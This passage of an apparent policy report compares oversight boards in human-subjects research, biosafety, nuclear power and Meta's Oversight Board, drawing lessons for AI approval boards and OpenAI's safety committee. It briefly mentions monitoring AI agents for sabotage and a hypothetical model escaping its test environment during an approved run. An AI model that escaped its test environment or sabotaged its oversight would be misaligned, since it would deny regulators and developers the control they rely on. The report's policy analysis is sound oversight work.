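The FDA's 4% includes only the most serious class of violation, and two thirds of OHRP's inspections followed an allegation that someone had broken the rules, so OHRP's higher figure of 42% does not mean that it oversees much worse boards. But OHRP found violations by the board in 52% of its 29 routine inspections. Although this sample is small and was not chosen at random, it suggests that inspectors who watch meetings and read dozens of files may find problems that a lighter check would miss.

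The agencies also used unreliable data to decide which boards to inspect. Both consider the number of studies a board reviews, but the boards report this number themselves. One organisation with eight boards added up all its studies and reported the total for each board, so its workload appeared eight times as large as it was.

OHRP's enforcement can also stall after an inspection. In 2013 it concluded that consent forms for a trial at 22 sites had not told parents about all the foreseeable risks to their premature babies. The trial randomly assigned the babies to lower or higher levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range, and more of the babies on lower oxygen died. OHRP began compliance action against the lead university but put the action on hold until it had written guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, which it was still finalising in January 2023.

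GAO found that neither agency had examined how well ethics boards protect people, and even frequent inspections would not show this. Inspectors check whether a board follows the rules, such as keeping minutes and having written procedures, but a board can do all of this and still approve a dangerous study.

GAO made four recommendations in 2023, and HHS agreed with them. In May 2026 GAO still listed all four as open, two of them partly addressed, and the latest progress it described dated from mid-2024. Independent boards handle a large share of the FDA's clinical research reviews, but the FDA found that they made up less than 5% of the boards it had picked for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the FDA can manage. The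 agencies had set up a working group on how to measure effectiveness but had not adopted a measure.

GAO suggested, among other things, sending boards mock applications. A regulator could test an AI approval board the same way, by submitting a fictitious safety case with a serious flaw and seeing whether the board found it. The regulator would learn more about the quality of the board's review than it would from inspecting the board's files, but it would need people skilled enough to write a convincing case.

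### Biosafety committees and public minutes

A biosafety committee's approval is also a condition for starting much of the work it reviews. The NIH guidelines have no clause like section 46.112, but a university official who let an experiment begin after the committee had refused it would put the university in breach of its grant terms. NIH could then suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other genetic engineering research at the university. It could also require the university to get NIH's approval for some or all such projects. In practice, NIH usually asks the institution to correct the problem and continues the funding. The 2007 order that shut down research on dangerous microbes at Texas A&M came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under a separate law.

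NIH relies heavily on institutions to report their own failures. Institutions must report significant violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. NIH says the public can get these reports through a freedom of information request.

According to NIH, institutions must now publish minutes online for every biosafety committee meeting held on or after 1 June 2025. Before that, they had to provide minutes only on request, so a laboratory's neighbours had to know the committee existed before they could ask what it had approved. Published minutes also let a committee's peers spot a poor decision, but they are less useful for finding work that never reached the committee.

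NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would go further. Committees would have to use a standard template and approve their minutes by the next meeting. The institution would then have to post the minutes immediately, with any permitted redactions, keep them online for at least five years, and publish reports of incidents. Before doing any research under the policy, an institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance, much like the one OHRP suspended at Johns Hopkins.

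NIH's draft would also encourage institutions to report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH promises not to use these voluntary reports for enforcement unless an organism escaped or someone caught an infection. AI developers might be more open about near misses under a similar promise. The public would still learn about serious incidents, and the regulator could study the other reports without using them as evidence against the companies that sent them.

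### The policy on dangerous gain-of-function research

Biologists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to study how it might become so on its own. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for the riskiest of these "gain-of-function" experiments and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment.

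For research that might fall under this ban, the policy sets up a new chain of review:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the research could meet the definition and signs a statement about it.
2. If it could, the scientist and an institutional review entity, a new committee of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest, write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
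4. A single federal review body studies these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to pay.

The new committee has less formal power than a biosafety committee. It helps the scientist write the case for the project and checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan, but the policy gives it no explicit veto. The federal body has none either, since it only advises. The binding decisions are the ban and the agency's choice about funding.

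The policy is tougher on self-classification. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say that the rules do not apply to them. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Funding agreements will also make compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf for a share of the money. This would give employees a financial reason to report a laboratory's false statements.

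In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban's broad categories could impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and better training. A broad definition makes it harder for scientists to design experiments that avoid the rules, but it also leaves them less certain about what is legal. Some may drop useful work because a mistake could cost them five years of funding.

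The policy also has gaps. Laboratories without federal money do not have to follow it, though refusing to adopt similar safeguards may count against them when they seek federal grants or contracts. The ban mostly excludes purely computational work, including the design of new organisms with software. The policy is also inconsistent about who needs a review entity, since one passage requires it of institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous and another requires it of every institution with federal money for life sciences.

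The system is not yet complete. The policy called for the federal review body by 18 October 2026 and guidance for institutions by 17 November, and it gives institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. NIH began its pause on potentially dangerous projects with notices in May and June 2025, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In September 2026 it was still holding those projects until it had written its own rules. Work already under way has therefore been waiting for a review body that did not exist when the pause began. AI developers would reasonably object to a similar pause, which a government could avoid by setting up the approving body before requiring approval for training runs.

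AI developers have little research grant money to lose, but losing access to government contracts would hurt some of them, and those that sell a lot to the government might worry about whistleblower lawsuits.

### Advice from the committees, orders from the regulator

At a nuclear plant, the manager can overrule the plant review committee. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's older model licence terms, the committee recommended in writing whether the manager should approve a change. If they disagreed, the manager's view prevailed, but the committee had to notify a company vice-president and the off-site safety review committee within 24 hours, so the manager could not easily hide the disagreement from headquarters. The off-site committee also had only an advisory role, and reported to senior executives.

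The binding rules are in the plant's licence. Its technical specifications list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running and how long the operator has to repair each item. If both of a reactor's emergency diesel generators fail, for example, a typical licence gives the operator two hours to get one working. If neither works by then, the operator must begin shutting the reactor down. No committee has to meet, and managers do not have to weigh the cost of a shutdown against a risk that may seem remote.

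An AI developer's licence or safety policy could include limits of this kind. For example, if the system that monitors AI agents for signs of sabotage stopped working, the developer might have an hour to repair it before having to pause the agents. An approval board would set these limits in advance, when nobody was under pressure to keep a particular run going.

The NRC relies on its own inspectors, as well as what operators tell it, to check compliance. It normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, who can enter the control room unannounced, read the committees' minutes and question the staff. It moves them to another site after some years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. The operator of Davis-Besse still misled the agency, so having inspectors on site does not guarantee that they learn everything.

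When the NRC finds a violation, it can fine the operator more than $300,000 for each day the violation continues. It can also order the licence changed, suspended or revoked, with immediate effect if safety requires it. A shutdown usually costs a large operator more in lost electricity sales than the fine does.

### Peer pressure and insurance

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own reviewer, has none of these powers. About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching the staff work and looking for bad habits that paperwork would not reveal. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It has traditionally shared the results with the chief executives of all the operators, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know the grade.

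Insurance makes INPO hard to leave. The NRC requires an operator to carry about $1 billion of property insurance for each site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor after an accident. Most operators buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The insurer has required its members to belong to INPO, so an operator that quit to avoid a bad grade could lose the insurance it needs to keep its licence.

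INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. During the shutdown, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the directors of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, that their restart plan did not address senior management's failings. The company's two top executives left within months. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989.

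Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that its influence depended on the NRC. Operators listened to their peers partly because the regulator might otherwise step in. An AI industry version of INPO would lack this backing, so a developer that received a bad grade could leave the organization. No American regulator licenses training runs, and developers do not need a mutual insurer's cover to operate.

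## What the boards have approved, refused and missed

An approval board's record is hard to interpret. A high approval rate may reflect a careless board or careful applicants, and nobody can count the accidents a board has prevented. If a committee sends an experiment to a more secure laboratory and nobody falls ill, the ordinary laboratory might have been just as safe. Failures are easier to find because they lead to investigations, so a list of well-known cases makes any board look worse than it is.

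The most useful evidence comes from cases where outsiders can check a board's decision. Investigators have sent ethics boards a study they designed to be unacceptable, and researchers have compared how different boards handled the same application. After a serious accident, officials with legal powers sometimes work out what a committee knew and when. Most decisions by these bodies have no such check.

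### How much of the Oversight Board's advice Meta has taken

The Oversight Board has published more than 200 decisions since January 2021 and overturned Meta in most of them. Meta is probably right far more often than this suggests, because members choose cases that look difficult or important. In 2024 the board received about 558,000 appeals and issued 65 decisions, roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half of the 65 were summary decisions, which cover posts where Meta reversed itself after the board asked about them. Meta found those mistakes quickly once it had a reason to look again, so there must be many similar ones among the appeals the board did not select.

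The board's recommendations could have a wider effect, since one policy change can apply to billions of users. In its 2024 annual report, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had implemented, was working on or already did 74% of its 317 recommendations. Because that figure includes unfinished work and things Meta already did, it doesn't mean that Meta has carried out three quarters of the recommendations. The board's August 2025 breakdown is less favorable to Meta.

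| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says that it did it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, at once or after studying whether it was feasible | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its response or changed its meaning | 26 | 8% |

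Outsiders can therefore confirm that Meta has fully carried out about a fifth of the recommendations, or a third if partial changes count. (The rows add up to 315, and the first four make up 77% of that total, compared with the board's figure of 74%.) If Meta was already doing what the board recommended, the recommendation may have changed nothing. The trend is good, though, as the number of recommendations with published proof of full or partial implementation rose by 32 in a year.

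Meta's own progress report for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, some of which combine similar recommendations. Meta marks 21 entries complete, 49 in progress and 17 long term, and says it will give no further updates on the other two. "Complete" means that Meta has finished working on a recommendation, even if it has done only part of what the board wanted.

In one case, the board asked Meta to give researchers quick access to the Content Library, a database of public posts that replaced a tool called CrowdTangle. The board said it would consider this done when Meta gave it a list of CrowdTangle's former users and at least 75% of them had received access within three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, but described a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete. Meta also labels the board's request to compare community notes with fact-checking "in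 progress", although it is still assessing whether it can do so.

An AI developer could report an equally impressive number of accepted recommendations. To prevent this, an approval board would have to write a test for each recommendation, as the Oversight Board now does, and decide for itself whether the developer had passed.

### What changed for users

The board has persuaded Meta to release some figures on what happened after particular changes. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company now more often tells users when it has removed their posts because a government reported them as illegal. Notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. The board had also complained that Meta responded too slowly to its "trusted partners", charities and researchers who report dangerous posts. Meta resolved 69% of their reports within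 five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, even though it was receiving four times as much material.

Other figures measure activity more than benefit. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 after a board recommendation. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items and clicked the labels on 6 million of them to learn more. These figures show that the labels are common, but not whether they stopped anyone from being fooled.

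The board has also itself tried to measure the effect of a rule change. Meta had removed many posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", when they referred to people it had designated as dangerous. After Meta relaxed this rule, the board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas around the start of the later period, which would probably have made the word more common under any rule.

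Meta might not have made these improvements without the board, but they mostly concern notices, labels, response times and exceptions to rules. On larger matters, such as cross-check and the end of Meta's fact-checking program in the United States, the board learned the important facts late or had no say in the decision.

### The surgical gel that did not exist

The clearest test of commercial ethics boards was a GAO sting operation, described in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Investigators invented a medical device company, a doctor and a gel called Adhesiabloc. Their fake study plan called for surgeons to reduce scarring after an operation by pouring a large amount of the gel into the patient's abdomen. The investigators gave the gel features that federal guidance associates with significant risk, and sent the plan to three commercial boards.

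Two boards refused to approve it because they saw serious dangers and no good evidence that the gel was safe. The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it unanimously after one of its reviewers judged the gel probably very safe. Congressional investigators found that Coast had approved nearly all of the more than 350 studies it had considered in the previous five years.

Coast's chief executive complained to Congress that GAO had deceived the board with forged documents. The forgery does not explain Coast's decision, because the other two boards saw the same documents and rejected the study on its scientific merits. Boards do have to trust applicants to some extent, though, and few real companies name doctors who do not exist.

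After the sting, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new subjects into current ones. It later closed. Its files had shown its approval rate for years, but the rate alone didn't prove that the board would approve something dangerous. The sting did, because the correct decision was known in advance.

GAO also invented an ethics board and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services. A real company then asked this board to approve its part in a trial involving invasive surgery. Officials said they did not check whether registrations were true, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile. As GAO reported in 2023, the department has since noted on its website that registration is no sign of a board's competence. A public register of AI approval boards would need the same warning unless somebody checked the entries.

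GAO tested only three boards and did not pick them at random, so the result does not show that a third of commercial boards would approve a dangerous study. It also tested no university boards. The test does show how a sponsor can benefit from a choice of reviewers, because a real company with a bad study would have needed only Coast's approval, even though the other two boards did their job.

### One study, 43 answers

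*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American ethics boards. Most described how boards were organised, how long reviews took or what boards asked applicants to change. Boards often disagreed about how to apply the same federal rules, and there was little evidence on whether review protected the people in the research.

Boards can reach very different decisions about the same research. Green and colleagues (2006) wanted to observe how 43 primary care clinics in the veterans' health system followed treatment guidelines, and they needed approval for each clinic. One clinic's board exempted the project from review, ten used the expedited process, 31 sent it to the full board, and one refused it as too risky. The project involved no experimental treatment.

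Local boards sometimes have good reasons to differ. For example, a study may be riskier in a hospital without an intensive care unit. But local conditions could hardly explain such a wide range of answers about an observational study. Some of these boards must have been too strict or too lenient, but the comparison does not show which. The strict boards may have wasted time, or they may have seen a privacy risk that the others missed.

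A few researchers have come closer to measuring whether boards protect participants. People cannot give meaningful consent to a study if they do not understand the form, and many boards set a maximum reading level for consent forms. Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003) examined the model wording that boards at American medical schools wrote for researchers to use. Of the 61 schools that specified a reading level, only 8% met their own standard. On average, the text was almost three school grades too hard.

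More evidence has been published since 2011, but the main question remains unresolved. Nicholls, Hayes, Brehaut and colleagues (2015) found nearly 200 studies of the quality or effectiveness of ethics review around the world, but found no agreement on how to measure either.

An ideal experiment would compare reviewed studies with similar unreviewed ones, but leaving studies unreviewed would be unethical if review works. Serious injuries are also so rare that the experiment would need to include a very large number of studies. Even then, a death would not always mean that the board had made a mistake. The Johns Hopkins board asked for more evidence before it approved the experiment that killed Ellen Roche, but then accepted too little. Counting deaths would record that case as a failure and miss other cases in which the same request led a researcher to abandon a bad idea.

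### Committees that did not meet

Even less information is public about biosafety committees. No national figures seem to exist on how many experiments they refuse or change. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred institutions for the minutes of recent committee meetings to find out how the committees worked. The institutions had to provide the minutes on request.

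The group published the results as *Mandate for Failure* (2004). Many institutions did not supply usable minutes, and some sent mostly blacked-out pages. Some committees had not met for years or had no minutes to send. A few committees registered with NIH appeared to exist mainly on paper.

The Sunshine Project wanted tighter control of this research, so it wasn't a neutral observer. A committee that answered its letter badly may also have reviewed experiments well. But a committee that never meets cannot review anything as a committee, and this small group found such committees by sending a standard letter, after NIH's own oversight had missed them. Minutes must now go online, so anyone can repeat most of the survey without asking for them.

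### The infections at Texas A&M

The Sunshine Project's records requests also revealed a more serious failure. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University helped clean a chamber where researchers exposed mice to airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and debilitating fever. She became infected and was ill for weeks before doctors identified the cause in April. Federal law required the university to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) immediately, because *Brucella* was on the government's list of potential biological weapons.

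The university did not report it until a year later, in April 2007, when the Sunshine Project was pressing for documents under the Texas public records law. The group then obtained records of blood tests from 2006 whose results the university had also not reported. They indicated that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

On 30 June 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all work on the listed microbes and toxins. Its inspectors found further problems, including unapproved experiments and people working with microbes they were not authorised to handle. The university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

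The committee had the authority to review this research, but its approval depended on conditions that someone had to enforce in the laboratory every day. The committee could not learn from an accident that staff did not disclose, and neither could the federal regulator until an outsider asked for the files. An AI approval board would face the same problem if a model escaped its test environment during a run the board had approved and the developer's staff decided whether to report it.

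### Approving more dangerous viruses

In two well-known cases, biosafety committees knew what the researchers planned and approved it. The dispute is about whether the committees should have approved the work and whether they were the right people to decide.

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in nature.

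Wisconsin's biosafety committee had approved Kawaoka's experiments, and Fouchier had Dutch permits. A federal advisory board on biosecurity considered whether the work was too dangerous only when the papers were ready for publication. The viruses already existed, so the board could at most limit what people read about them. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It changed its mind the following March after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012.

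The laboratories' safety record is weaker evidence of the local committees' good judgement than it may seem. The committees had to judge whether the laboratories could handle the viruses safely, and their defenders usually point out that no one is known to have caught one. But a laboratory with a 1% chance of a serious escape each year would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the annual risk were 0.1%, that chance would be about 99%. Ten years without an escape therefore cannot show whether a committee accepted the smaller risk or one ten times as large, and the difference matters a great deal when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

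There have also been near misses. In December 2019 a trainee in Kawaoka's laboratory was working with infected ferrets when the hose supplying clean air to the trainee's protective hood came loose. Nobody fell ill, and the university judged that nobody had been exposed, but it did not tell NIH until February 2020.

In October 2022, Boston University researchers reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the coronavirus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. The combined virus, or chimera, killed 8 of 10 mice in one experiment. The early strain killed all the mice infected with it, and Omicron killed none.

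The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, and so had the Boston Public Health Commission, a city agency that issues its own permits for high-containment research. NIH had funded some of the team's other work, but its officials said the researchers had not told them about this experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and did not need NIH's permission.

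Whether the researchers made a virus more dangerous depends on which parent virus the chimera is compared with. Critics pointed out that it was far deadlier to mice than Omicron and might share Omicron's ability to evade immunity. The university compared it with the early strain and said the researchers had made that virus less dangerous. Both statements fit the mouse results. An AI developer could similarly call a new system safer than its most capable model, even if it is much riskier than the model it will replace. An approval board should therefore choose the baseline before the work starts.

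In both cases the committees did roughly what the rules required, which was to match the experiment to suitable containment. The rules contained much less guidance on whether the knowledge was worth the risk to people elsewhere. A university's own scientists and a few local residents are also an odd group to decide that question for everyone else. Boston's second approver had the advantage of being independent of the university, but it was still local.

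### The warning signs at Davis-Besse

The most detailed record of a failure comes from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio. Quality auditors and a review board at its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, missed a hole in the reactor, as did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's on-site inspectors.

The reactor's lid, known as the vessel head, is an 80-ton steel cap more than six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out and turn to steam, leaving the acid behind. Dry acid crystals do little harm to the steel, but a wet solution can eat through several inches of it a year.

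Engineers had long known about both cracking and corrosion. Inspectors found the first cracked nozzle of this kind at a French plant in 1991. Two years later, American operators argued that staff would notice acid deposits on the head long before the steel was in danger. The NRC accepted this reasoning, which depended on people cleaning the head, inspecting it carefully and acting on what they saw.

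According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, staff at the plant had many chances to find the leak:

- They found boric acid on the head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000.
- In 1998 they discovered that acid had damaged three nuts on a valve. One of the nuts had dissolved completely.
- They had to clean acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times by February 2002.
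- They normally changed the filters on a radiation monitor once a month, but by the end of 1998 acid was clogging them so fast that they changed them weekly, and later sometimes daily.
- From May 1999 the filters also collected a reddish-brown material. A laboratory identified iron oxide, or rust, and thought that it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

Staff had an innocent explanation for most of these signs. They blamed the deposits on leaking joints above the head, a familiar problem, and the clogged coolers on a change to some pipes. When they reversed that change in May 1999, the leak shrank but did not return to its normal level. It remained well below the limit in the plant's licence, so it did not force a shutdown. But a leak far too small to break the limit could still destroy the steel, so hard limits of this kind only work if someone has chosen the right quantity to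 measure.

The head was also hard to inspect because workers had to put cameras and cleaning tools through small openings around its base. In 1990 an engineer proposed cutting larger ones. The company cancelled the project in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. During the same decade the plant's engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123.

In the spring of 2000, workers washed the reactor head for one day. Someone then took away the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge, and the head was reinstalled on schedule. Some managers knew that acid remained on it.

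### What the company's own reviewers did

Davis-Besse had several groups that were supposed to question decisions like these. Its quality auditors reviewed the work done during the 2000 shutdown and praised the engineers for their "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly. The auditors relied on a written report and did not look at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes.

A separate independent safety engineering group had considered the proposal to postpone the larger openings. A company investigator said at a public meeting with the regulator that the group had seemed uneasy and had asked whether the work could happen sooner, but had then agreed to the delay, according to a transcript from the NRC (2002). The group also reviewed the search for the leak in 1999 and found several weaknesses, but little changed. The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to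 the quality auditors.

In 2001 the company's nuclear review board, its off-site safety review committee, noted that an active leak in the reactor's cooling system was fouling the air coolers. The plant's staff already knew this. The NRC task force concluded that outside reviewers had failed to connect the fouled coolers with the other symptoms. If the board had asked where the leak was and insisted on an answer before the reactor ran again, somebody might have looked under the acid.

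The board met regularly, but usually not at the plant during refuelling, the only time people could see the head up close. Lew Myers, the company's chief operating officer, told the regulator that managers had considered the plant too busy then to bring the board in. He said this was common in the industry, but that a shutdown might be a good time for members to watch how staff carried out safety programmes.

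The company commissioned an August 2002 evaluation of the review board. A later NRC staff briefing (2004) lists the board's "safety focus" among the deficiencies the company had identified, alongside weak engineering analysis and poor quality assurance. The company had been slow to see the board as part of the problem. Its first technical inquiry, FENOC's *Root Cause Analysis Report*, names a member of the review board as one of two people who helped assess management's decisions. He may have been well qualified, but he was helping to judge events that his own board had failed to stop.

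A second inquiry put most of the blame on management. The company's investigators told the regulator that managers had focused on producing electricity and had done the minimum the rules required, according to the transcript in NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002). Reviewers who worked for those managers had slowly come to accept the same standards. Rust on a filter and acid on a steel lid no longer alarmed them, because both had been there for years and the plant still ran.

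### The regulator's compromise

In the spring of 2001, inspectors found cracks running around several nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Such cracks are especially dangerous because they can cause a nozzle to break off. That August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, cracks of some kind had been found in every other reactor of the same make as Davis-Besse.

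FENOC wanted to keep the reactor running until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order that would have forced it to shut down by the end of December 2001, but the two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February. FENOC agreed to take extra precautions until then and to examine all the nozzles fully. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, has since criticised the NRC for shelving the order and disregarding its own staff's careful judgement.

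GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC's process for this decision lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so it used guidance on licence amendments and did not always follow it. It underestimated the risk, but even its estimate was above the level it normally accepted. It took more than a year to explain its reasons in writing.

In its defence, the NRC said in *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002) that it had not known about any leaking nozzles or corrosion when it agreed to the date. This was partly FENOC's fault, because the company had told the agency that its past inspections were more complete than they were. Acid deposits had hidden many of the nozzles from view.

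The NRC also had evidence of its own. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. Another inspector was examining the reactor head that same week. The agency regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, while the regional office concentrated on plants that seemed to be in more trouble. A regulator that inspects companies less when they have good reputations, as an AI regulator with few staff would have to, can fail to notice when a careful company becomes less careful.

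### The cavity and the penalties

The reactor shut down on 16 February 2002, and the examination found cracks in several nozzles. On 5 March, workers were repairing one of them when it tipped to the side, although six inches of steel should have held it firmly. Around it they found a cavity about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through the whole thickness of the head, down to a stainless steel lining only about 0.3 inches thick.

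The lining had held back the reactor's full pressure, though it was not designed to. It had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and the backup systems would have had to keep the fuel from melting. FENOC maintained in its first inquiry that the head would not have been expected to fail in the condition workers found it in. The NRC's analysts later put the chance of serious damage to the fuel during the reactor's last year of operation at about 6 in 1,000, which is very high for a nuclear plant.

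The inspection that the regulator had demanded exposed the damage, partly by luck, because the cavity was discovered only when the nozzle moved. The company had tried to postpone the inspection, and none of its internal reviewers had asked for it.

The reactor stayed shut for two years while FENOC replaced the head and many of the managers. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* puts the agency's fine at more than $5 million, the largest in its history. FirstEnergy also paid $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department over what it had told the regulator. Juries later convicted two former employees of misleading the NRC. The company's largest cost was the shutdown itself. Repairs and replacement electricity came to hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than it would have cost to cut larger openings in 1990.

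### One near miss in a good record

Davis-Besse was one of about a hundred plants then operating in the United States, and most of the others had similar committees. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. Reactors also shut down automatically less often because something has gone wrong. A typical reactor did so about seven times a year in 1980, but since the late 1990s it has usually gone a whole year without doing so.

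Committees probably deserve some credit for this. They read thousands of procedures and proposed changes, and engineers tend to prepare their work better when they know experienced colleagues will question it. But a nuclear plant's safety also depends on licence limits, simulator training, resident inspectors, visits from INPO, backup cooling systems and a thick containment building. Many of these improved at about the same time, after Three Mile Island. No one has found a way to separate the committees' contribution from the rest, and no operator has run a plant without them for comparison.

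The committees' failures also do less harm than they would elsewhere, because other defences remain. At San Onofre the company's reviewers accepted a flawed design, but operators detected the leak and shut the reactor down the same day. At Davis-Besse so many defences had failed that only a thin steel lining was preventing an accident, but the emergency cooling system and the containment building were still in place in case it broke. A developer that copied only the committees would be copying just one of these defences, and probably one of the weaker ones.

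## The safety boards that AI developers already have

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is supposed to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's is a committee of directors that can hold back a release, and Anthropic's is a trust that chooses most of the company's directors. Both have more formal power than a nuclear plant's advisory committees. But no regulator licenses the work they oversee, and outsiders can see very little of what they have decided.

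### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was helping to review his own management. Altman left the committee in September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). The committee then became an independent body under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Along with the full board, it gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

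The powers of OpenAI's safety committee grew again in October 2025. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Under the agreed terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair attends the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board. In decisions on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

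These terms give OpenAI something closer to an outside enforcer than anything Anthropic has. The attorneys general could presumably go to court if OpenAI abolished the committee, but they have no vote on particular models. The terms may not last. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

When Kolter took over, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee. He specializes in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios described him in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) as a member of both the nonprofit's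 and the company's boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano has worked for OpenAI and was also once a trustee at Anthropic, its main rival. He advises the federal centre that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Such overlapping roles are hard to avoid in a small field, and he probably understands the models much better than the directors he joined on the committee.

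The committee learns about new models mainly from the company leaders it oversees, who brief it on safety tests before major releases. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how a warning would reach the board under OpenAI's rules at the time. A technical team tested the models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year and had no protection from removal. The group could recommend taking no action if it thought the team's concerns were unfounded. The directors could overrule management, but they depended on this group to tell them when a case called for it.

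The committee has a different financial conflict from that of a commercial ethics board, which has to win repeat business. The committee's parent, the Foundation, owns a large stake in the company and pays for its charitable work partly out of that wealth. If the committee held back a valuable model, the Foundation could have less to give away.

### What OpenAI has reviewed and stopped

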